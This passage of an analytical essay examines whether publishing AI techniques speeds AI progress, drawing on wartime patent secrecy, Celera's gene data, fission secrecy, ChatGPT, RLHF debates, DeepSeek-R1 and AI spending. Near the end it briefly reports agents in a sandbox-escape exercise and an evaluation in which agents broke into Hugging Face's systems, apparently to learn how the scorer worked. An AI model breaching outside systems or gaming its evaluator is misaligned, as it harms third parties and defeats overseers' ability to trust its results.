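From July 1940 the US patent office could forbid applicants to disclose an invention. During the war it issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one application in 25. Many were for inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these later received over 1.5 times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year. Simply comparing secret and open patents would therefore make secrecy look helpful. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. Secrecy ended on a common date, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared both with open patents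 from the same field and year, and checked that patents officials had reviewed but left open showed no similar pattern.

Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after adjusting for the difference between the same years among open patents. Gross found no effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The loss of follow-on work also seems to have been temporary. Inventions with short secrecy were cited more by patents filed three or four years later, but this advantage faded among patents filed after that. The official record of citations only begins in 1947, so the study misses most of what happened during the war.

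Gross studied commercial use by checking Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The company may have been unable to sell its secret inventions during the war, though other products could have served the same purposes.

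The orders also changed who did the work. Firms with a large share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent there until at least 1960, especially small firms and those without a government customer. Besides keeping others from reading about these firms' inventions, the orders took away the firms' patent rights and often their sales. It is unclear whether invention slowed across whole fields, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, and Gross had no clean comparison group for judging total invention.

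### Celera's gene data

The company Celera began sequencing the human genome in 1999, in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. In 2001 Celera let anyone view its data, but companies had to negotiate a licence before using it commercially. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project resequenced that gene, in 2002 or 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used three comparisons to estimate how the restriction affected later research and products.

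| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in 2001 | 1.2 publications per gene by 2009, against 2.1; 3% used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% |
| The same gene before and after the restriction ended | 0.11 fewer publications a year while restricted, about 45% of the average |
| Celera genes freed in 2003 with those freed in 2002 | A lasting shortfall in knowledge of what the genes do |

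The first comparison exaggerates the effect because the public project had targeted genes with known medical value first. After adjusting for earlier interest in each gene, Williams puts the loss at roughly 20% to 30%. The third comparison is the most useful for estimating a delay. Research on the genes freed in 2003 recovered to the same yearly rate but didn't make up for lost time. The data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each additional year of restriction, although the differences are statistically significant in only some of the years.

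These figures concern individual genes. Celera's genes were about 6% of the total, so even if nobody had switched to other genes, a loss of 20% to 30% on them would have reduced research on all genes by less than 2%. Celera may also have sped up the field by entering it. The public project had planned to finish by 2005, and moved its target up to 2003 after Celera announced its plans.

Gross's temporary loss and Williams's constant one-year shortfall both look more like one-off delays than a permanently lower rate of progress. That favours the version of the model in which ideas only add up, which gives the shorter delay. However, studies of individual inventions would probably miss a slight slowdown across a whole field.

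### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In the patent studies, delay was a side effect, whereas the physicist Leo Szilard wanted secrecy in order to delay a technology. In January 1939, German chemists published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to withhold such results.

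Joliot's team published evidence of the extra neutrons in March. Two groups at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, had found them at about the same time and agreed to delay their papers, though Fermi was reluctant. Szilard's allies then asked Joliot to hold back his next results. He replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia groups then published their papers, and on 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. On 24 April, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

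Secrecy probably couldn't have gained much time at this stage. Three groups had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, using equipment that many laboratories owned. Joliot's refusal ended the scheme, but any outsider could have ended it by publishing.

The next result was much harder to reproduce. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption and found the material promising. Szilard insisted on keeping the figure secret, and Fermi gave in after the head of the physics department took Szilard's side. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working for the German project, measured about twice the absorption and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Impurities in his graphite are the usual explanation. The German project instead relied on heavy water from a single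 plant in Norway, which the Allies later sabotaged and bombed.

Historians disagree about whether the withheld figure caused this. Physicists from the Allied project, including Hans Bethe, thought Germany gave up graphite because of Bothe's mistake, which publishing the American measurement would have exposed. The historian Mark Walker gives the mistake much less weight. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurity problem in 1941, and Walker says the army still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much. If Walker is right, the secret changed little. Even if he is wrong, a German reactor wouldn't have led directly to a bomb, because in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort close to the scale of the American one, which cost about $2 billion.

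Under either account, secrecy affected the follower but not the date of the first bomb, because the Americans kept using their own measurements. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### What applies to AI

Disclosing an invention in a patent is safer for the discoverer than publishing an AI technique, because people who read the patent can learn from the invention but can't simply copy it. Google patented the transformer, yet its rivals use the design freely. Publishing an AI technique should therefore spread its direct use faster than the patent studies suggest, but the rise in research spending that followed the 1999 law may not occur in AI. Gross's finding that firms left their fields also applies poorly to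 AI, because a laboratory that keeps a method secret can still sell products built with it. Celera's restrictions are closer to releasing a model under a restrictive licence than to keeping a training recipe secret.

AI also moves faster. The 1999 law sped up disclosure by 1.5 to 2 years, which is longer than most of the AI lags described earlier. Hegde and colleagues counted citations over ten years, and the 2017 transformer paper is not yet ten years old. They found that research spending rose most in industries where new inventions build on recent ones. That suggests a given delay matters more in a fast field, but the fastest industries they studied were probably still slower than AI is now.

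The patent studies average over thousands of inventors, and those with few other sources of information gained most from disclosure. Foreign inventors benefited more from the 18-month rule, towns benefited from their first patent library, and secrecy orders hurt outsiders more than government contractors. The few companies that could build transformative AI first resemble the contractors, because they hire each other's staff and study each other's products. The average effects therefore probably overstate how much publishing helps these companies. The exception is techniques that are as hard to test as graphite was, which may include methods that help only at scale.

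Finally, an inventor near a patent library could often use an idea with modest means, but a developer needs enormous computing power to use a new training method at the frontier. Studies in which many small inventors produced 18% more patents are therefore weak evidence about a field where most readers of a paper can't afford to apply its method. The fission case is a closer comparison, because German physicists could read most of the same papers as the Americans until 1940, but their government never paid for the factories.

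## Adding the effect of attention and investment

What a laboratory discloses can affect whether anyone pays for the factories. A striking result may persuade investors and rival managers that a line of research is profitable, and their money may then speed up AI more than the technique does. The model of lags above leaves out this effect because compute in it grows at the same rate whatever anyone publishes.

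Attention and investment form a feedback loop. A disclosure draws attention, and some of the people who notice it decide that the direction is promising. They put money and staff into it. The money buys computing power for experiments and larger models, and the new results draw more attention. Some of these links are well documented, but others are inferred.

| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
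| Disclosure to attention | Dated search volumes, posts and user numbers | Very little |
| Attention to belief | A few accounts from people inside laboratories | What managers would have believed otherwise |
| Belief to money and talent | Spending plans and numbers of new researchers | How much of either is due to one disclosure |
| Money to compute and experiments | Company accounts and chip sales | How much goes into research and how much into serving customers |
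| Compute to further results | The strong relation between training compute and performance | How much sooner a given result came |

The chain is a loop, but whether a small early push grows into a large effect on the date depends on whether it moves the field ahead once or raises its growth rate. Suppose capabilities grow exponentially and a disclosure puts the field one week ahead. The field then reaches every later milestone one week early, however distant the milestone is. If the disclosure instead permanently raises the growth rate by 2%, a goal four years away comes about four weeks sooner and a goal eight years away about eight weeks sooner. A single burst of investment mostly moves the field ahead once, while sustained investment can raise the growth rate.

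The loop can also multiply investment. Nobody has measured how much more investment the results of each extra dollar attract, but if it were 30 cents, each original dollar would lead to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ $1.43.

### GPT-3's paper and its demonstrations

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. It deliberately made the paper dull and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Until 11 July, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak. They then jumped to 36% and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, about eight weeks after the paper.

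Cottier takes these figures from the researcher Toby Shevlane, who also collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 tweets every three hours. The most popular tweets Shevlane found came from early users of the API, who showed that GPT-3 could write working code. The paper had described the same model, but few people outside the field could tell from it what the model was useful for.

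Searches and tweets measure the public's interest, but a research director at DeepMind could have found the paper without Twitter. Cottier is very uncertain whether the excitement changed what leading developers did. He estimates that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, but that estimate doesn't separate the effect of the excitement from the effect of the paper itself.

The search data may also show which countries noticed. Interest, as a share of all Google searches, was highest in China. South Korea's level was about a third of China's, and the United States ranked 17th, with about a ninth of China's level. The South Korean company Naver was the next developer to announce a comparable model, and a Chinese group had by then attempted one called PanGu-alpha. The match is suggestive, but few people in China use Google, so the Chinese figure describes an unusual group.

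### How followers lower each other's costs

Once several groups are working in the same direction, the diffusion cascade described earlier begins, and each group's by-products help the next. Cottier scored these by-products from 1 to 5 by how much they had helped, giving software tools a 5, details of methods scattered across papers a 4, and small open models and datasets a 3 each.

The software library Megatron-LM shows how a cascade works. The chip designer NVIDIA published it in September 2019, along with a language model based closely on OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the software it later used to train GPT-3, but in 2021 NVIDIA published a version of Megatron-LM that could spread a very large model across thousands of chips. Meta used the library for OPT-175B, the Israeli company AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and the volunteers of EleutherAI and BigScience for their own models.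 Withholding this software therefore delayed others only until NVIDIA published a substitute, which it had good reason to do because it sells the chips that such models need.

EleutherAI in turn published the Pile, a large collection of training text. It couldn't afford to replicate GPT-3 itself, but Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3.

Attention also brought these groups computing power. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free because it wanted to test them and learn what customers training large models would need. French research agencies gave €3 million worth of computing for BigScience's model, BLOOM.

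A cascade mostly reduces the need for skilled staff, and salaries are the smaller part of the cost. Cottier estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (90% interval: 64% to 98%). Tools that halved the salaries would therefore cut the total by only 6% or 7%, though they matter more to a group that can't hire the engineers it needs at any salary. He also concluded that sponsored compute in the West had so far only helped smaller groups reach where the leaders had been in 2020. A cascade can still bring transformative AI closer indirectly, if leading companies adopt the tools or hire people who gained their skills on these projects.

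### ChatGPT and the method behind it

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a product drawing attention that its method had not. In that method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an early version in 2017, and his team at OpenAI had applied it to language models by 2019. In March 2022 OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, which describes nearly the same method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

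OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost nine months after that paper. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said it couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in early February.

If OpenAI had withheld the InstructGPT paper but still released ChatGPT, the public would hardly have noticed, so most of the attention came from releasing the product. Some of it also had other causes. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced the excitement to a cycle between influential promoters and the media, after studying company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles.

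Researchers responded as well, but this didn't make methods more open. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) examined about 17,000 papers and found an influx of new authors. Industry's share of the papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less.

### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at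 least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed first about the technique. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use its chat interface and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have had a similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. Habryka thought a model trained this way would have been harder to control, and especially harder to stop from saying offensive things, which had made earlier chatbots fail.

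Two of OpenAI's earlier models offer a rough test of how much full RLHF improves on imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. The test is rough because OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods, and because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings.

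Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Someone replying in the same discussion guessed that poor training was to blame instead, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether others would have used RLHF anyway. Habryka said that apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by then. But DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Its senior researcher, Geoffrey Irving, had led the language-model work on RLHF at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, so Sparrow is better evidence of researchers bringing ideas with them to new employers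 than of independent discovery.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about ChatGPT's effect on investment than it first appeared. Christiano initially called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment worldwide, including large companies' internal spending, and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a total that broad by 2% to 5%.

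| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Easy access to models that were better than people realised | RLHF |
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% of a broad total | $10 billion, the same amount |
| Effect of the release on the arrival of AGI | 1–4 weeks sooner | 8–16 weeks sooner |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do, which is close enough to transformative AI here. Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted went into more ambitious research than most AI spending did, so each dollar mattered three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense. After seeing the UBS figures, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

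Habryka had derived the $10 billion from a guess about how much investment varies. He thought it might vary by half between years, and that new products explained half of that, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would then account for 8% to 20% of the products' share. Christiano objected that if people listed everything that had supposedly moved AI investment, such as the transformer, good chips and the existence of OpenAI, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. But he then corrected himself in Habryka's favour. When effects are independent, their squares add up to the total variance, so a hundred separate effects of $10 billion would fit a standard deviation of $100 billion:

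100 × 10² = 100²

That correction also weakens his check on claims about who sped up AI (described in the section on rediscovery), because many moderately large effects can be real at the same time if some speed AI up and others slow it down.

### What spending did after ChatGPT

Later spending doesn't settle the dispute. Capital expenditures at Alphabet, Google's parent company, were $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, so the race with Microsoft barely changed its spending in the first year. Spending then rose to $52.5 billion in 2024. The time needed to plan and build data centres could explain the delay, but by 2024 the company was also responding to GPT-4 and to its own customers.

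OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have realised how good language models were by then at the latest. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI, and the two companies announced a deal in January 2023. At least some of that investment would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

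On the other hand, $10 billion now looks small compared with later investment. Based on the figures below, combined annual capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is on course to rise by about $480 billion between 2024 and 2026. If ChatGPT caused even 5% of that increase, its effect in 2026 alone would be $24 billion.

### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell by 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if developers could train good models so cheaply, they would need fewer chips.

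Much of this information was a month old. In December, DeepSeek had published the cost of the final training run for its base model, about $5.6 million, and the stock market had hardly reacted. In the days before stocks fell, DeepSeek's app had become the top free app in Apple's US App Store. As with GPT-3, the large reaction came when many people could try the model.

American laboratories responded within days, at least in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its smaller reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced in December that it would do so around the end of January. A clearer change came in August 2025, when OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had said shortly after R1's release that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open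 models.

Several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek in releasing their weights. Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as a reason. This is one of the few cases where a company has linked its own decision to someone else's disclosure. But Alibaba has more recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

The feared fall in spending did not happen. Eight days after NVIDIA's shares fell, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025. It raised this to $85 billion and then, in October, to $91–93 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta revenue soars but so do AI expenses* (2025). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said his company was still increasing its investment in AI.

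R1 may not have caused the increases. In early January, before R1 came out, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI data centres for its financial year, and Meta had raised its plans before the shares fell. But the later increases make it unlikely that R1 reduced spending much. It may have raised spending by making AI cheaper and so more widely used, or it may have hardly changed spending at all.

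### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year.

Cloud computing revenue is also growing fast. The figure for Google Cloud comes from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and the figure for Microsoft's Azure comes from *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026). NVIDIA reports its own sales, for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

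| Latest quarter | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, four companies | over $210 billion | +84% |
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion | +103% |
| Microsoft Azure revenue | $33.2 billion | +48% |
| NVIDIA data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | +110% |

Extra enthusiasm would take time to turn into extra computing power. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that NVIDIA has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. When chips are this scarce, some of any new money raises prices or takes computers away from other buyers. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so only about a quarter of each dollar it receives covers the direct cost of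 what it sells.

The source of the money is changing too. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $9.1 billion in the quarter, and Love and Soper describe record borrowing and sales of shares across the industry. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount after its results, erasing nearly $500 billion in market value. Companies that raise money from investors to build data centres depend more on investors' confidence than companies that pay out of profits. A disclosure that changes investors' minds, in either direction, could therefore affect spending more now than R1 did in 2025.

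### Avoiding double counting

An estimate of the effect of disclosure should exclude spending that sales would have funded anyway. A laboratory that keeps its method secret still sells the product and uses the income to buy chips. Contracts signed in advance give some idea of how much spending is backed by sales. According to S&P Global (2025), in autumn 2025 customers had signed up for $200 billion of future services from Amazon's cloud business and $155 billion from Google's. These contracts run for several years, and some of the customers are AI companies that rely on investors' money, so part of the demand still depends on expectations.

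Spending plans announced before a disclosure make a better baseline than the previous year's spending. For example, in January 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta already planned to spend a combined $490 billion to $520 billion that year. By October, they planned to spend $550 billion to $570 billion. A technique published in February could therefore explain at most the increase of about $55 billion, and other events since January, including the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue, would account for some of that.

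Two other forms of double counting are easy to miss. Cottier's six-month figure for Google and DeepMind already includes the effect of any decision there to spend more because of GPT-3, so adding that spending separately would count it twice. A forecast that extends past growth in compute already includes the money that past excitement attracted, so only a departure from that trend should be added.

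The remaining money may have been brought forward, or it may be money that nobody would otherwise have spent. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars a product had moved, and by how long. The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters. It assumes that transformative AI arrives once total spending reaches a fixed amount, which would take four years without the disclosure. In one version, spending stays at $200 billion a year and the required total is $800 billion. In the other, spending doubles every year, from $200 billion in the first year to $1,600 billion in the fourth, and the required total is $3,000 billion. In every row, the disclosure appears to add $10 billion to spending in the first year.

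| What the disclosure changed | Arrival if spending is flat | Arrival if spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion came six months early | No change | No change |
| $10 billion that nobody would have spent, once | 18 days sooner | 2 days sooner |
| 5% more spending in every year | 70 days sooner | 24 days sooner |

Money that comes six months early makes no difference in this model, because total spending returns to its old path long before the goal. In reality, researchers might learn something useful from the early experiments, although some of that gain would be lost as the easy improvements ran out. The one-time extra $10 billion matters less when spending is growing, because by the fourth year the industry spends that much in two days.

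The doubling version also gives results close to Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT. A lasting increase of 2% to 5% brings the date forward by 10 to 24 days, which is within Christiano's range of one to four weeks. If each extra dollar has three to five times as much effect, as Habryka believed, the 5% becomes 15% to 25% and the date moves forward by 10 to 16 weeks, close to his range of 8 to 16. Neither of them wrote down a model like this, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that they disagree less about the $10 billion than about whether that money was unusually well targeted at AGI.

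Both estimates hold only if the increase in investment lasts. If the extra money came only once, the effect would be about a week, even with Habryka's multiplier.

A disclosure could also move the whole path of spending forward, which has a much larger effect than moving one sum. If ChatGPT started the boom 15 weeks before GPT-4 would have, and spending then ran 15 weeks ahead of schedule every year, transformative AI would arrive about 14 weeks sooner in the doubling version. Spending would also have been about 22% higher from the first year. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by only 2% in 2023, which is evidence against such a large, immediate shift, though the jump in 2024 might have come a little later without ChatGPT. An effect of between one week and three months seems reasonable for the release of ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper probably accounts for only a small part of that effect,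 because rivals had nearly nine months to act on the paper and mostly waited for the product.

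## Subtracting the progress that disclosure slows

The estimates so far mostly count the progress that disclosure speeds up, but disclosure can also slow AI down later. It may use up easy improvements that others would soon have made, make the next technique less profitable to find, change how hard rivals race, or alarm people enough that they hold AI back. Any of these would reduce the estimate. Disclosure would delay transformative AI only if their combined effect were larger than the original gain.

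### Payback

In 2023, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that speeding AI up today often slows it down later. His main example was language-model agents, programs that call a language model many times to plan and carry out a task. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they put only millions into agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a small extra investment could later produce a large improvement. Christiano calls this built-up, unused potential an overhang.

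Early work on agents would use up part of the overhang. Researchers would make the easiest improvements while the area was small, and the many people who joined later would find fewer left to make. Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. If p is the payback,

net gain = early gain × (1 − p)

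A ten-day gain shrinks to five days at Christiano's central guess and to one day at the top of his range. Publishing would cause a net delay only if it slowed other progress by more than ten days, which is outside his range. So if he is right, publishing an improvement to agents still brings transformative AI closer, but by less than it first seems.

He gave a larger example in an online discussion the same year. He thought that if developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached the level of early 2023 by 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years, again a loss of one half.

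That figure applies to a neglected area, not to AI research in general. In a footnote, Christiano notes that payback must average zero over all forms of progress, because if everything moved forward by a day, AI would arrive exactly a day sooner. Some forms must therefore have a negative payback, meaning that a day gained now brings the goal forward by more than a day. He expects a negative payback for more and better computing hardware and a positive one for software. If software and hardware contributed equally to progress and software had a payback of 0.5, hardware would need a payback of −0.5, making a day gained in hardware worth a day and a half.

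Christiano also thought overhang mattered less for making language models more efficient than for improving agents, so his guess of one half is probably too high for a training method that triples effective compute.

Separately, he guesses that an extra day for technical safety research will be about twice as valuable once AI is very powerful, and he expects the value of a day for policy work to double several times. Losing one day now and getting half a day back later would then be at worst an even trade, but transformative AI would still arrive half a day sooner. He also suggests that the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because progress from that point would have been slower and easier to regulate. That could be true even if transformative AI arrived years earlier as a result.

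### What a payback of one half implies

Christiano doesn't derive his figure, but a simple calculation shows what would produce it. Suppose further progress depends on a list of improvements in one area. Making one of them early saves the later, larger workforce only the time it would have needed to make it:

payback = 1 − (pace of work now ÷ pace of work later)

The payback is 0 if research in the area never speeds up, 0.5 if it later runs twice as fast, and 0.9 if it later runs ten times as fast. On this reading, Christiano's range covers everything from no speedup to a tenfold one.

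The formula also helps explain why the average is zero. If the whole field moves forward by a day, its hiring, budgets and factories do too, so the faster pace also arrives a day sooner and the field stays a full day ahead. A published technique, however, moves only part of the field.

Subtracting the slowdown in progress can lead to double counting. The lag model described earlier compares arrival dates, so it already includes whatever rivals find for themselves in the meantime. But it assumes that research effort stays the same (or, in one version, grows steadily), so it leaves out a later rush of people into a neglected area. Only the slowdown from such a rush should be subtracted from the model's results.

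Williams's study of Celera's genes is a rough test of how much later slowing offsets the early gains from disclosure. If the offset were large, research on the genes that stayed restricted for an extra year should have run faster than normal after the restriction ended. It returned to the normal rate but didn't make up the lost year, which suggests an offset near zero. However, funding for those genes wasn't surging. Spending on AI has grown very fast, so the offset in AI could be much larger.

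### Momentum, spending and serial research

Critics of Christiano's argument reply that progress builds on itself, so a small early step should make a big difference later. Christiano mentions this view in a footnote and says he hasn't really seen anyone lay it out.

The difference in capability grows over time, but a field that is a week ahead still reaches every later milestone only a week early. This is true even if growth keeps accelerating, as long as its pace depends only on the level reached so far, because the field then follows the same path from a point slightly further along.

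Momentum alone therefore leaves nothing to subtract from the gain. This is a reason not to halve the gain, but not a reason to increase it. A day gained early would bring transformative AI forward by more than a day only if the disclosure also sped up things that otherwise follow their own timetable, such as the construction of chip factories.

Investment could do this. Christiano accepts that better agents would attract money to AI in general, which is one reason he was unsure whether speeding them up would be good. But he thinks that this investment, too, would be followed by slower growth. If laboratories buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year. The next increase has to wait until TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes more chips, and the one after that until it builds new factories.

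The chip shortage of 2026 fits this argument. But large orders also lead suppliers to expand, and NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers more than tripled in six months. If a disclosure brings such an order forward by a year, the extra capacity should also come earlier. The payback may therefore be high when money buys up existing chips but negative when it results in new factories, as Christiano himself expects for hardware.

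Payback is also low when research has to happen in a fixed order. Suppose a result takes six two-month experiments, each dependent on the last. The work takes a year however many people join. Publishing the results of the first two experiments saves four months, and none of that is lost later, because a larger workforce couldn't have run those experiments any faster. If the result depends on 60 independent improvements, a workforce ten times as large might make them ten times as fast, which would give a payback of 0.9.

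Some AI research has to happen in sequence, and some can be done in parallel. A large training run can take months whatever the budget, but after o1 showed that the approach worked, many teams could collect problems and test training settings at the same time. Christiano allows that progress depends partly on serial time, but still expects early investment to slow later progress significantly.

### What happened to agents

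Some of Christiano's expectations about agents were specific enough to check by 2026, and he was right that agents would become important. Software engineers now say coding agents make them much faster. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and, during the exercise, found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. If agents were neglected in 2023, they had a lot of untapped potential, as the overhang argument requires.

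Christiano was less right about how developers would improve them. He described agents that combine steps a person can understand, with the language model writing out its reasoning and passing readable results from one step to the next. A critic discussing his essay predicted that companies would instead use more end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a system on whether it completes a whole task rather than whether each step looks sensible. Christiano guessed that this would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

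Reasoning models largely settled the disagreement. Christiano expected written reasoning to give models a growing advantage over immediate answers, and it did. But the critic was closer to being right about the training, because OpenAI and DeepSeek got much of that advantage through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers.

Christiano also wrote that agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Whether agents had reached human-level usefulness by then is debatable, but the incident counts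 against his expectation.

This history suggests that payback differs between techniques. In 2023, developers tried to improve agents by writing instructions and control programs around existing models. That work probably lost much of its value once companies could train models to plan for themselves, so publishing it a few months early would have had little lasting effect, and its payback may have been close to 1. Later developers built on training methods like the one in the R1 paper, so the payback for those methods was probably well below one half.

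The overall pace of AI can't show whether payback happened, because nobody knows how fast AI would have improved if fewer people had worked on agents early. The fact that AI kept improving quickly after 2023 therefore doesn't rule payback out.

### Incentives to find the next technique

A laboratory that can't keep a technique to itself has less reason to pay for finding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method costs $100 million to develop and earns $30 million a month until rivals have it too. The method is worth developing if the lag is six months, because it earns $180 million, but not if the lag is two months, because it then earns only $60 million.

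Bostrom traces this argument back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Sharing an idea lets everybody use it cheaply today, but the hope of a temporary monopoly encourages people to fund the next idea. A rule that pushed all developers to publish could therefore slow AI down in the medium term, even though existing techniques would spread faster.

Much of the incentive would survive, however, and Bostrom gives several reasons why firms do research that they can't keep to themselves:

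- Original research keeps a firm's staff skilled enough to understand and use what others discover.
- Copying takes time, so the discoverer has a head start even after publishing.
- A firm that is first to know that something has become possible can trade on that knowledge.
- A discovery can raise the value of something else the firm owns. A mining company that learns how to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits, even if competitors copy the method.

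For an AI company, the equivalent of the ore is its data centres and customers. NVIDIA's release of Megatron-LM fits the same pattern, with chips as the ore. Researchers also want to publish to show potential employers what they can do. Bostrom expects this motive to be strongest among the most talented young researchers, whom labs compete to hire.

Openness can also make research cheaper, since researchers duplicate less work and firms spend less on patent negotiations. Bostrom found the effect of a general rule ambiguous because of these savings and the remaining incentives.

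Suppose a rule shortened the lag from one year to three months. In the lag model, the goal would arrive three months sooner if ideas only add up, and almost six months sooner if they build on each other. To cancel this gain, the rule would have to weaken incentives enough to reduce the output of new techniques by about 15% in the first case and 30% in the second. That is possible if the chance to keep results secret is a main reason for doing research, but it seems unlikely if companies mostly want better models for their own products.

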